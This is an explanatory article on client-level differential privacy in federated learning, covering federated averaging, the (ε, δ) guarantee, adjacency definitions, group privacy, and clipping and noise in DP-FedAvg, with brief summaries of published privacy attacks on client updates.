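# Client-level differential privacy in federated training, the moments accountant, and releasing only the final model

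## Federated training and differential privacy

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients, which may be phones, users or hospitals. A central server sends the current model to the clients, which train it on their own data and send back only the resulting changes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. By 2019, Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard, Apple was using it in the QuickType keyboard of iOS 13, and groups of hospitals and financial firms were trying it, as Avent, Kairouz and colleagues noted in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019).

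Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on one participant's data. Federated training needs this limit because a model can reveal what a client contributed even though the client's data never moved. Client-level differential privacy applies the limit to everything one client contributes. Training achieves this by capping the size of each client's contribution and adding random noise, which usually reduces accuracy. The strength of the guarantee depends partly on what an observer sees. Someone who sees every version of the model has more information than someone who sees only the final one, and researchers have only partly determined how much this difference affects the guarantee.

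### Federated averaging

The standard training algorithm is federated averaging. It proceeds in rounds, and each round has the same steps:

1. The server picks a random subset of the available clients. A phone typically qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends each chosen client the current model wₜ, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters).
3. Client k starts from wₜ and splits its own nₖ examples into small batches. For each batch it computes the gradient g, the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, and takes a small step of size η the other way: w ← w − ηg. It may go through its data several times.
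4. The client ends up with its own model wₖ and returns it, or equivalently returns its update uₖ = wₖ − wₜ.
5. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and adds the average to the model: wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ/n) uₖ, where n is the number of examples on all the chosen clients together.

The local steps make the method practical because they reduce communication, which is the scarce resource on phones. If each client computed just one gradient on all its data, the procedure would be ordinary gradient descent spread over many machines, which McMahan and colleagues call FedSGD. Compared with FedSGD, taking several local steps cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments.

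Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks may not produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of digit classifiers, each trained on its own 600 images. The averaged network did better on the full training set than either original when the two had started from the same parameters, but did badly when they had started from different random ones. In federated averaging, every client in a round starts from the same parameters, wₜ.

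Avent and colleagues write that training for phone applications typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, with 50 to 5,000 devices per round. A single training run therefore produces hundreds or thousands of intermediate models, and each goes to some of the clients.

### What an update gives away

An update can't contain more information than the data behind it and usually contains much less, but even that can reveal a lot. McMahan and colleagues pointed out an extreme case in their original paper: if a text model takes as input a list of which words occur, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. Avent and colleagues concluded that federated learning without further protection offers no formal guarantee of privacy.

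A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one that targets federated fine-tuning, in which several parties jointly fine-tune a language model. The gradient of a linear layer is a weighted combination of the vectors that entered the layer. The server that receives a client's gradient can therefore run a candidate text through the model and check whether the vector reaching the layer lies in the space spanned by that gradient. If the vector lies almost entirely in that space, the text was very probably in the batch. In tests on four language models and four text datasets, the attack separated members from non-members almost perfectly in most settings, using gradients from a single round.

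This setting favours the attacker, because each client sent the gradient of a single batch of 16 texts. In real federated averaging, each client takes many local steps, which makes its update harder to interpret. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested that case with ten clients, an image classifier and one pass over the local data per round. Seven existing attacks, some run from the server's position and some from another client's, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

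Gradient inversion reconstructs a client's training data from the gradient it sends. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026), the server looks for a first-layer neuron that only one image in the batch activates. Dividing that neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the image exactly. The server then subtracts the image's contribution from the whole gradient, which leaves other neurons with only one unrecovered image, and repeats the process. A server that did not tamper with the model recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128. The attack works only in the narrow case where the client sends a single gradient and the network begins with a fully connected layer.

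In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) reach a much less alarming conclusion about attacks that search for an input whose gradient matches the one the client sent. They judge reconstruction improbable for modern image classifiers and object detectors in realistic configurations, even when the batch holds one image. Their conclusion does not cover closed-form attacks like the one above, or attackers who have a good model of what the client's data look like. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that leakage depends heavily on the architecture, the training procedure and the attacker's prior knowledge.

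Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that gradient inversion might expose patient information in the local model weights, and the providers did not extend the project. Testing against known attacks could not have fully resolved the regulator's concern, because a better attack may appear later. Differential privacy is attractive here because its bound on privacy loss holds for every attack on the released output, including those not yet invented.

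### The (ε, δ) guarantee

Let A be a randomised training procedure. Let D and D′ be two collections of data that are identical except that one of them also includes a certain client's data. Following the definition in Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair (in either order) and every set O of possible outputs,

P[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

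The definition can also be applied to single training examples instead of clients, which gives a weaker guarantee. The strength of the guarantee also depends on how the two collections may differ. Some definitions allow one client's data to be replaced instead of added or removed, which makes the guarantee for a given ε roughly twice as strong as it is here.

One client's participation can raise or lower the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0, the output does not depend on the data at all, so it is useless. A model can still learn patterns that many clients share, because the guarantee compares training with and without one client, and those patterns appear in both cases.

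The parameter δ allows for failure of the ε guarantee. In the worst case that the definition permits, a procedure could fully expose each client's data with probability δ. The expected number of exposures among n clients would then be δn, so Ponomareva and colleagues recommend a δ far below 1/n. With a million clients and δ = 10⁻⁸, the expected number is 0.01. Failure is less abrupt with the Gaussian noise used in federated training, because a somewhat larger ε still holds when the stated one does not.

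The parameter ε limits how much the output of training can change an attacker's belief that a client took part. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) studies this kind of attack on people whose writing was used to fine-tune a language model. The attacker needs only some samples of a person's writing, not the exact training texts. Suppose the attacker starts at 50% belief, which is odds of 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probability with the client to its probability without. Ignoring δ, that ratio is at least e^(−ε) and at most e^ε. For ε = 1, the odds rise to at most 2.718 to 1, so the belief can rise to at most 2.718/3.718, about 73%, and can fall no lower than about 27%.

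| ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

Ponomareva and colleagues report that analysts usually choose an ε below 1 for simple statistics, while values up to 10 are common in deep learning. Read literally, the bound in the bottom row guarantees almost no privacy. Actual attackers should do worse than these ceilings, because the bound also covers an attacker who already knows every other client's data. But much of the protection then depends on what the attacker doesn't know, which the guarantee doesn't measure. Judging such claims has become enough of a practical problem that the US standards institute NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

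### Adding noise, and adding up

How much noise does a given ε require? That depends on how far one client can move the quantity in question. The sensitivity of a function f is the largest possible distance between its values on two collections that differ by one client:

Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖₂.

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line length (the L2 norm). A count of the clients who have typed a certain word has sensitivity 1. A sum of raw model updates has no finite sensitivity, because an update can be any length. Private federated training therefore has to shorten long updates before adding them.

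The Gaussian mechanism computes f(D) and adds independent normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ, to each of its coordinates. For ε below 1, the classical formula says that

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

is enough for (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Take the word count, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The square root is about 5.3, so σ is about 10.6. On a count of 50,000 phones nobody would notice an error of that size. On a count of 20 hospitals it would drown the answer. The noise depends on what one client can do and not on how many clients there are, which is why large populations get privacy so much more cheaply. For ε of 1 or more the classical formula no longer applies, and other analyses take its place.

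Two properties turn this mechanism into a training method. The first is post-processing, which means that no computation on a differentially private output can weaken its guarantee unless the computation uses the original data again. If the server adds noise to the combined update in each round, the models it builds from those noisy updates keep the guarantee, and so do the models' predictions. The privacy analysis therefore doesn't have to cover the neural network itself.

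The other property is composition. When repeated releases draw on the same data, their privacy losses add up. In the simplest bound, the total ε is the sum of the ε of each release, and likewise for δ. This bound is valid but too loose to be useful for federated training. If a run has 1,000 rounds and each is (0.1, 10⁻⁹)-private, the total is (100, 10⁻⁶), and since e^100 is about 10⁴³, that ε provides no meaningful protection. The simple sum treats every round as if it produced the worst outcome for the client, which is very unlikely when each round uses fresh noise. Better accounting methods, above all the moments accountant, give a far smaller bound on the total for the same noise.

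### Who sees what

A privacy guarantee covers particular outputs, so its meaning depends on who sees which output. Avent and colleagues distinguish several kinds of observer in a federated system, three of which matter most here.

| Observer | What it normally sees |
|---|---|
| The server | Every client's update and every intermediate model |
| A participating client | The model at the start of each round it joins |
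| A recipient of the final model | The last set of parameters only |

If the server adds the noise, it has already seen the raw updates, so the guarantee doesn't protect clients against the server. The server-side attacks of Deng and colleagues and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi would work as before. Clients can instead add noise before sending their updates, but noise strong enough to protect each update on its own usually ruins the model. A compromise is to combine the updates where the server can't see them individually. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, each of n clients then needs to add only about 1/√n as much noise. Clients have to trust the cryptography or hardware that combines the updates, rather than the server.

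A participating client receives only the models from the rounds it joins. A phone may join one round out of thousands, while a hospital in a group of ten may join every round and so hold the complete sequence of models. An attacker who controls many phones can also piece together much of the sequence.

Recipients of the final model see only that model. They are often by far the largest group, since a keyboard model may go out to hundreds of millions of devices. People who can only query the model for predictions see even less. One system can therefore have several values of ε at once, such as a larger one for the server's administrator and a smaller one for the analysts who receive results.

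As Ponomareva and colleagues explain, the usual privacy calculation treats the whole sequence of noisy gradients as the output, even when outsiders receive only the final model. By post-processing, the resulting ε also holds for someone who receives only that model. Their ε may be smaller than that of someone who watched every round, but post-processing doesn't show by how much.

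## Protecting a whole client instead of one example

The (ε, δ) inequality compares training on two collections of data, D and D′. It can protect one typed word or everything a person has typed, depending on the pairs of collections for which it has to hold. Researchers call such pairs adjacent. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, distinguished two kinds of adjacency:

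- Two collections are example-adjacent if adding or removing a single training example turns one into the other.
- Two collections are client-adjacent if adding or removing all the examples of a single client turns one into the other. The paper's term is "user-adjacent", since each client there is one user.

In training data for a next-word predictor on phone keyboards, every typed word is an example. One person contributes thousands of examples and may type the same private phrase many times, so hiding one occurrence does little to protect it. Client-level privacy hides all of a client's examples together, and its ε doesn't depend on how many there are. Other names for example-level privacy include item-level privacy and NIST's *event-level privacy*, whose unit is one event, such as a transaction or a row in a table.

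### Adding, removing or replacing a client

A definition of differential privacy has to state both the unit it protects and how that unit may differ between D and D′ (*How to DP-fy Your Data*, 2025). Under add-or-remove adjacency, the client is present in one collection and absent from the other. Under replacement adjacency, as *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) defines it, both collections contain the same number of users and exactly one user's data differ.

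A variant called zero-out adjacency still counts an absent client but treats its update as all zeros. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), which describes Google's keyboard models, uses this variant. Ponomareva and colleagues regard the ε values for zero-out and add-or-remove as essentially equivalent in meaning. Replacement is a stricter requirement than either.

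The reason is that replacement can double the sensitivity. Suppose the clients' updates, each shortened to a length of at most S, are added together. Removing a client with update u changes the sum by ‖u‖, which is at most S. Replacing u with another update u′ changes it by

‖u′ − u‖ ≤ ‖u′‖ + ‖u‖ ≤ 2S.

The change reaches 2S when both updates have length S and point in opposite directions. In one dimension with S = 1, this happens when a client's update switches from +1 to −1. Replacement doesn't double the worst-case change for every quantity. For example, a count of the clients who have typed a certain word changes by at most 1 whether a client is added, removed or replaced.

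A general conversion works for any training procedure A. Let D₀ be the collection without the client in question, and let D and D′ contain two different versions of that client's data. Applying the add-or-remove guarantee twice gives

P[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D₀) ∈ O] + δ
≤ e^ε · (e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ) + δ
= e^(2ε) · P[A(D′) ∈ O] + (1 + e^ε)δ.

An add-or-remove guarantee of (1, 10⁻⁸) therefore implies a replacement guarantee of (2, 3.7 × 10⁻⁸). *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (2018) gives the same factor of two for ε, whether the unit is an example or a user. If δ must stay fixed, ε can more than double.

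Add-or-remove limits what an attacker can learn about whether a client took part, while replacement limits what an attacker can learn about the data of a client known to have taken part. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, measured the gap between the two guarantees for single examples. They fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier on 500 images in each of 2,500 runs, using a target example in half of the runs and a substitute in the other half. In the strongest version of this test, the target and substitute contributed gradients of the maximum length in opposite directions. An attacker who saw only the current model, not earlier ones, guessed which of the two a run had used. The attacker's error rates gave a lower bound on the true ε.

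That lower bound exceeded the ε that standard software reports, which assumes add-or-remove adjacency, but stayed close to the ε for replacement. The gap was harder to exploit when the attacker could choose only an input, not a gradient. The lower bounds from these weaker attacks exceeded the add-or-remove ε in fine-tuning, mainly when each example had a high chance of entering a batch, but not in a network trained from scratch.

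The distinction between add-or-remove and replacement matters for a consortium of hospitals, whose membership is often public. When it is, an add-or-remove ε limits disclosure of whether a hospital took part, which everyone already knows. The relevant figure is the larger ε for replacing one hospital's data with different data.

### Why an example-level guarantee does not scale up

It would be convenient to train with example-level privacy and then convert the result into a guarantee for clients. A conversion does exist, under the name of group privacy, and it extends the two-step argument above to k steps. Suppose a client has k examples. Remove them one at a time, which gives a chain of collections D₀, D₁, …, D_k in which each neighbouring pair is example-adjacent. With δ = 0, every link costs a factor of e^ε, so

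P[A(D₀) ∈ O] ≤ e^(kε) · P[A(D_k) ∈ O].

For a client with k examples, the client-level ε is k times the example-level ε. McMahan and colleagues experimented on posts from 763,430 Reddit users, with 1,600 tokens (roughly, words) for each. If each token counts as one example, an ε of 0.1 per example, which is strong protection, becomes 160 for the whole user. The bound then allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of e^160, or about 3 × 10⁶⁹, so it guarantees the user practically nothing.

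The δ term gets worse even faster. Each link adds another δ, and the links before it multiply that δ by e^ε each. The total is

δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

For ε = 0.1 and k = 1,600, the multiplier is about 3 × 10⁷⁰. Training would need an example-level δ of roughly 3 × 10⁻⁸⁰ to give the user a δ of 10⁻⁹.

The converted guarantee is also weak for much smaller groups. Ponomareva and colleagues limit each user to 20 examples and convert an example-level guarantee of (2, 10⁻²⁴) to a user-level guarantee of (40, 4.7 × 10⁻⁶). Their formula for δ is simpler and looser than the exact sum above, which gives 3.7 × 10⁻⁸, but ε is 40 with either formula.

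Group privacy assumes the worst case, in which all of a client's examples push the model in the same direction. Most people's sentences don't do that, so the actual leakage is usually far below the bound. But a person who types the same phone number fifty times comes close to the worst case, and client-level privacy should cover that repetition. McMahan and colleagues judged the conversion impractical for their problem. Limiting the number of examples per user can strengthen the guarantee, but keeping only 10 of the 1,600 to bring ε down to 1 would discard more than 99% of the data. They instead limited the length of the client's whole update, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how many examples produced it.

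A client-level guarantee is easy to convert to an example-level one. Changing one example is one way to replace a client's data, so a client-level guarantee of (ε, δ) under add-or-remove adjacency gives every example a guarantee at least as strong as (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ). This holds however many examples the client has.

### When a client is not a person

Client-level privacy protects whatever the system treats as a client, which may not be one person. For Google's keyboard, the client is a device. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* points out that this amounts to user-level privacy for someone with a single phone. If a family shares a tablet, the guarantee is stronger than user-level because it hides everything the whole family typed on it.

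Someone whose phone and tablet both take part in training gets a weaker guarantee, since removing that person means removing two clients. The keyboard models that Google had launched had device-level ε values between 4.49 and 13.69, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. For a person with two devices, group privacy doubles the lower ε to about 9, with a δ of 9 × 10⁻⁹. The higher ε, from a Portuguese model trained on an estimated population of 830,000, doubles to 27.4, with a δ of about 9 × 10⁻⁵. That δ is much too large, at some seventy times 1/n. A calculation specific to Gaussian noise would give better numbers than this generic conversion, but a second device would still weaken the guarantee.

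Hospitals have the opposite mismatch, because one client holds the data of thousands of people. In *Fed-IGTD*, Chushig-Muzo, Milara and colleagues (2026) converted public tabular datasets, such as diabetes and credit records, into images and trained image classifiers on them. They divided each dataset among five simulated institutions and trained with client-level privacy, which they explicitly say protects an institution's participation and not the individual rows.

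A client-level guarantee also gives patients some protection. Changing one patient's record can change the hospital's update, but the update's length is still limited, so the patient's ε is at most about twice the hospital's. However, the noise has to be large enough to hide the entire hospital, so protecting patients this way badly hurts accuracy when there are only five clients.

*Fed-IGTD* also mixes up the two kinds of adjacency. Chushig-Muzo and colleagues set the sensitivity of the summed updates at S for a client "joining, leaving, or arbitrarily changing its update". That is correct for joining and leaving, but an arbitrary change can move the sum by 2S. Elsewhere, they double the sensitivity when one row replaces another. Their reported ε therefore applies to adding or removing an institution, and the ε for changing its data is larger.

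The hardest case is a patient who has visited two of the participating hospitals. *Subject Granular Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Marathe, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "subject" for a person whose records may be held by several clients. Under its definition of subject-level privacy, two collections are adjacent if they differ in all the data of one subject, wherever those data are. Example-level privacy is not enough for a patient with many records, and neither is client-level privacy if those records belong to more than one client.

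Client-level privacy protects a patient with records at several hospitals less with each additional hospital, but the protection doesn't vanish, so Marathe and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that it doesn't protect such a patient. Deleting the patient's records can change each hospital's update by up to 2S, so with two hospitals the sum may move by 4S. Under the generic conversion, the patient's ε is then about four times the client-level ε. For a patient with records at ten hospitals it would be about twenty times, which in practice may well mean no useful guarantee.

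The alternative is for each hospital to protect its own patients during local training. Marathe and colleagues tried two ways of doing this:

- The first treats all of a person's records in a training batch as a group and increases the noise to match the group's size.
- The second averages each person's gradients within the batch before combining them with other people's, which limits how much one person can contribute.

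Under either method, the privacy loss of a patient who appears at several hospitals still adds up. *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy* (Liu and Li, 2026) applies simple composition to hospitals instead of rounds. If k hospitals each independently give a person an (ε, δ) guarantee, the combined guarantee is (kε, kδ).

When each hospital randomly flips a yes-or-no answer, the number of hospitals an attacker needs to identify someone from the outputs is proportional to (log n)/ε², where n is the size of the population. Halving ε therefore quadruples that number. The proof assumes that each person has at most one record per hospital and that the hospitals' outputs are independent once the secret is fixed. Real medical histories often violate the first assumption and probably the second.

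In experiments by Marathe and colleagues, subject-level privacy lowered model performance compared with example-level training. The grouping method lowered it by 15% on a dataset of handwritten characters and 18% on text from Shakespeare. The averaging method lowered it by 22% on the handwriting and did much worse on the text. The researchers left finding a subject-level method with good accuracy as an open problem.

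### Client-level guarantees and client-side noise

"Client-level" can also refer to where the noise is added, which determines whether clients have to trust the server with their exact updates. This is separate from adjacency, which determines what the guarantee hides.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning*, study training in which every client adds Gaussian noise to its parameters before uploading them. They call this noise "client-level", but they define two collections as adjacent if they differ in one data sample held by one client, so their stated guarantee is example-level. Their main result is a privacy bound that levels off as training continues. Extending this bound to whole clients would require either group privacy, with the drawbacks described above, or a new proof.

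Both choices can vary within a single system. In the first stage of *Fed-IGTD*, each client adds noise to summary statistics of its own table, which protects single rows. In the second stage, the server adds noise to the sum of the updates, which protects whole clients. Client-side noise can also protect a whole client. Marathe and colleagues tested a version in which each client adds enough noise to hide all its data, but it did far worse than their grouping method on both datasets.

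| Who adds the noise | Guarantee for one example | Guarantee for one client |
|---|---|---|
| Each client | Sun and colleagues; first stage of Chushig-Muzo and colleagues | User-level local privacy in Marathe and colleagues |
| The server or central trainer | The image classifiers of Pradhan and colleagues | McMahan and colleagues; second stage of Chushig-Muzo and colleagues |

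## One training round, from clipping to noise

McMahan and colleagues used DP-FedAvg to train their language model on Reddit posts under client-level privacy. The algorithm modifies federated averaging by capping the length of each client's update and adding Gaussian noise to the average. Geyer, Klein and Nabi independently proposed a very similar algorithm at about the same time in *Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2017).

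### The steps of DP-FedAvg

Before training starts, the server fixes the sampling rate q, the clipping bound S and the noise multiplier z. It also gives each client a weight between 0 and 1. A client with nₖ examples gets the weight vₖ = min(nₖ/n̂, 1), where n̂ is a cap, so examples beyond the cap bring no extra influence. W is the sum of the weights of all clients in the population. A round then runs as follows:

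1. The server includes each client with probability q, independently of the others, so the number of participants varies from round to round.
2. Each chosen client downloads the model wₜ, trains it on its own data and computes its update uₖ = wₖ − wₜ.
3. The client clips the update to length S: ūₖ = uₖ · min(1, S/‖uₖ‖).
4. The server adds up the weighted updates, Σₖ vₖūₖ.
5. It divides the sum by qW, the total weight it expects in a round.
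6. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = zS/(qW) to every coordinate.
7. It adds the noisy average to wₜ, which gives the next model, wₜ₊₁.

Clipping shortens an update without changing its direction. With S = 15, an update of length 30 shrinks by half, while one of length 10 stays the same.

In the version by Geyer and colleagues, the server picks a fixed number of clients per round and clips their updates itself. It adds noise with standard deviation zS to the sum, then divides. The order of these two steps makes no difference, because division also scales the noise.

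### How far one client can move the average

The noise has to match the sensitivity of the average, which for DP-FedAvg is at most S/(qW). The proof is short. Suppose client k joins a round. The sum changes by vₖūₖ, and the denominator qW stays the same, so the average moves by

vₖ‖ūₖ‖/(qW) ≤ S/(qW),

because vₖ is at most 1 and ‖ūₖ‖ is at most S.

The proof depends on a constant denominator, but W changes by up to 1 when a client joins or leaves the population. The server therefore has to fix W in advance rather than recompute it from the exact list of clients.

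A fixed denominator makes the average somewhat too short when few clients turn up and too long when many do, although it is right on average. The obvious alternative is to divide by the weight that actually turned up, with a floor to keep the denominator from getting too small:

Σₖ vₖūₖ / max(qW_min, Σₖ vₖ).

This clipped-denominator average has a sensitivity of at most 2S/(qW_min). The factor of two arises because a new client changes both the numerator and the denominator, and each change can move the average by up to S/(qW_min). In one dimension, suppose 100 clients of weight 1 all send −S and one more client sends +S. The average goes from −S to −99S/101, a move of 2S/101, or almost twice S/100. McMahan and colleagues found that models trained equally fast with either average, so they kept the fixed denominator, which needs less noise.

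In the Reddit data every client has weight 1, so qW is the expected number of clients per round. With S = 15 and 1,250 expected clients, the sensitivity is 15/1,250 = 0.012. A noise multiplier of z = 1 then gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.012 on every parameter, which did little harm to the model's accuracy. With S = 20 and 100 expected clients, the sensitivity is 0.2, and noise of that size destroyed the model's accuracy.

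The number of parameters helps explain why. The model had 1.35 million of them, and independent noise of size σ on each of d parameters has a total length of about σ√d. For σ = 0.2 that is about 232, while an average of updates clipped to 20 can't be much longer than 20. For σ = 0.012 the noise has a length of about 14, which is still large next to updates of at most 15. But the noise points in a new random direction each round, so it largely cancels over thousands of rounds, while the updates keep pointing in related directions.

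Both settings have the same noise multiplier, z. The difference comes mainly from the number of clients, since doubling the clients per round halves the noise in the average at the same z. But a larger q increases the total privacy loss over the whole run, which the accountant calculates.

### Why the local gradients need no accounting

The sensitivity proof does not depend on how a client computes its update. Whether a client takes one gradient step or a thousand, its clipped update can change the sum by at most S. In the Reddit experiments, each client took 20 local steps per round, one for each batch of 80 tokens, but the privacy analysis counts only one noisy release per round. The 20 gradients stay on the client, which sends only the clipped update.

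Heikkilä (2024) also observes, in *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, that the protection under client-level privacy does not depend on the number of local steps. However, more local steps usually produce a longer update, which loses more to clipping unless S is also increased.

Some earlier federated algorithms clipped every local gradient and added noise to it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning*, write that this appears unnecessary, since the intermediate steps stay private on the client, and that it badly hurts performance. Their criticism is right for client-level privacy, but the scheme they criticise aimed for example-level privacy, where the criticism is less convincing because hiding one record can take much less noise than hiding a whole client.

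The client also has to clip the update rather than the trained model. A model usually has a much larger norm than one round's update, so clipping the model requires a larger S and therefore more noise. Zhang and colleagues also prove that clipping the model can prevent training from reaching the right solution. If every client's model has a norm of at most S, so does their average, which rules out any solution with a larger norm.

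### Choosing the clipping bound

A large S requires more noise because σ is proportional to S, but a small S causes clipping to distort the average, an error called clipping bias.

If three clients have one-dimensional updates of −1, −1 and +2, the average is 0, so without clipping the model doesn't change. Clipping with S = 1 shrinks the third update to +1, so the average becomes −1/3 and the model moves towards the two clients with shorter updates. More training doesn't remove this bias, which comes from the differences in length. If all updates were equally long, clipping would scale down the average without changing its direction.

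A lemma in *Differentially Private Federated Learning With Time-Adaptive Privacy Spending* (2025) bounds the bias. In its simplest case, the bias is at most the mean squared length of the updates divided by S. Doubling S therefore halves the bound, but it also doubles the noise. The bound is loose. In the example above, it gives 2, while the true bias is 1/3.

Zhang and colleagues measured the bias by training image classifiers without noise, with S at half the average update length. When data from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was unevenly distributed, clipping lowered the accuracy of the older AlexNet network by 7.3 percentage points but that of ResNet-18 by only 1.6. ResNet-18's updates were much closer in length, as the theory would suggest.

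Clipping can even improve the trained model. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three clients whose individual best values for a single parameter are 4, 1/2 and −1/6, while the best value for all three together is 0. If every client trains to completion in each round, plain federated averaging settles at the mean of the three individual values, 13/9. Clipping with S = 1 brings the result closer to 0, at 2/3, because it limits how far the client at 4 can move the average. With one local step per round, however, plain averaging reaches 0, while the clipped version stops at 1/2.

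Many convergence proofs assume that no update is ever long enough to need clipping. *Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (2026) drops that assumption for a method that keeps the model on a curved surface within the space of parameters. Its error bound covers any number of local steps and participating clients, and includes a clipping term that shrinks only with a larger clipping bound, not with further training.

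A neural network has many layers, and their updates can differ greatly in length. McMahan and colleagues compared two ways of clipping them:

- Flat clipping treats all the layers as one long vector and shortens it to S.
- Per-layer clipping shortens each layer j to its own bound Sⱼ, with the bounds chosen so that √(Σⱼ Sⱼ²) = S.

The model had 11 parameter vectors, each clipped to a length of at most S/√11. The length of the whole update is then at most S, so the sensitivity and the noise are the same as for flat clipping. Per-layer clipping keeps one layer with a very long update from shrinking all the others, but it can change the direction of the whole update. In these experiments, any S between 10 and 20 had at most a small effect on the speed of training.

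The best S also changes during training. The same noise does more harm late in a run than at the start. After 4,885 rounds, McMahan and colleagues got better results by lowering S to 7.9 and σ to 0.0048. They lowered both in proportion, so z and the privacy loss per round stayed the same.

### Setting the bound from the updates themselves

Trying many values of S takes a lot of computation, and each trial on private data adds to the privacy loss. Experience from other tasks is a poor guide because typical update lengths vary widely. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) reports typical lengths from 0.22 to 135 across six federated benchmarks. The clients' own updates could determine S, but S would then depend on private data.

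In each round of Geyer and colleagues' method, the server sets the clipping bound S to the median length of the unclipped updates, without adding noise to the median. They concede that this is, "strictly speaking", a violation of privacy, but consider the leakage small and leave a private version to future work.

The leakage is probably small in most rounds, but the guarantee has to cover the worst one. Suppose 50 clients send updates of length 1 and another 50 send updates of length 10, all in the same direction. One more client then determines the median, and so S. If its update has length 1, then S = 1 and the clipped sum is 101. If its update has length 10, then S = 10 and the sum is 50 + 510 = 560. That client can change the sum by 459 because S affects how the server clips the other updates, but the server scales the noise for a change of at most S.

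Andrew and colleagues adjust S privately, one small step per round. Along with its clipped update, each client sends one bit: 1 if its update was within the current bound and 0 if it was too long. The server adds noise to the total and divides by the expected number of clients, which gives a noisy estimate b̃ of the fraction of updates that needed no clipping. It then sets the bound for the next round:

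S ← S · exp(−0.2 · (b̃ − 0.5)).

If 80% of the updates fit within the bound, S falls by about 6%. If none do, it rises by about 10%, so 23 such rounds in a row would increase it tenfold. S settles near the median update length, and a target other than 0.5 would make it follow a different quantile. The new S depends only on the old one and a noisy count, so by post-processing it is safe to use and even to publish.

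The extra privacy cost is tiny, because each client adds only one bit. The server can subtract one half from every bit before summing, so that one client changes the count by at most 1/2. If σ_b is the noise on the count and z is the noise multiplier the whole round should satisfy, the updates need the slightly larger multiplier

z_u = (z⁻² − (2σ_b)⁻²)^(−1/2).

With 100 clients, z = 1 and σ_b = 5, the noise multiplier for the updates is 1.005, half a percent higher than z. The estimate b̃ is then within 0.1 of the true fraction about 95% of the time, which is accurate enough for adjusting S.

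On the six benchmarks, Andrew and colleagues compared clipping at the median with the best fixed S they could find in hindsight. The median did better on three tasks, about equally well on two and worse on one, a logistic regression on Stack Overflow posts where unusually heavy clipping worked best. They advise starting with a very small S, because it grows quickly if it is too low, whereas starting too high adds a lot of noise at the beginning.

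The median remains a popular choice for setting the clipping bound. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) uses the median length of one round's updates as the bound for the next. Such a rule is private only if the server measures updates that already contain noise, or adds noise to the median itself.

*DP-LAC* (Mehmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026) devotes the first round to a private vote on the bound and doesn't ask the clients about it again. Each client works out which of a list of bounds would suit its own update, and the server picks the winner from a noisy tally. The server then measures the model's loss on public validation data and lowers the bound S in proportion whenever the loss falls. If the loss drops from 0.60 to 0.57, S drops by 5%. This uses no more of the privacy budget, because the server only evaluates already-private models on public data.

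DP-LAC did well at fine-tuning a small language model with 1,000 clients. In one comparison, without the vote, every method started at S = 8 with a privacy budget of ε = 2. DP-LAC reached 70.5% on a two-way sentiment task, while a fixed bound and the method of Andrew and colleagues both stayed near 56%. However, starting that high favours a method that lowers S quickly, and it goes against the advice to start low. DP-LAC also needs public data that resemble the private data. When there are none, a variant by Mehmood and colleagues uses a third of the privacy budget to estimate the clients' losses.

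### Who adds the noise

So far a trusted server has added the noise, which is called central differential privacy. In local differential privacy, each client protects its own update. *DisAgg* (2026) uses the term distributed differential privacy for the compromise between the two, in which each client adds a small share of the noise and a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the noisy updates.

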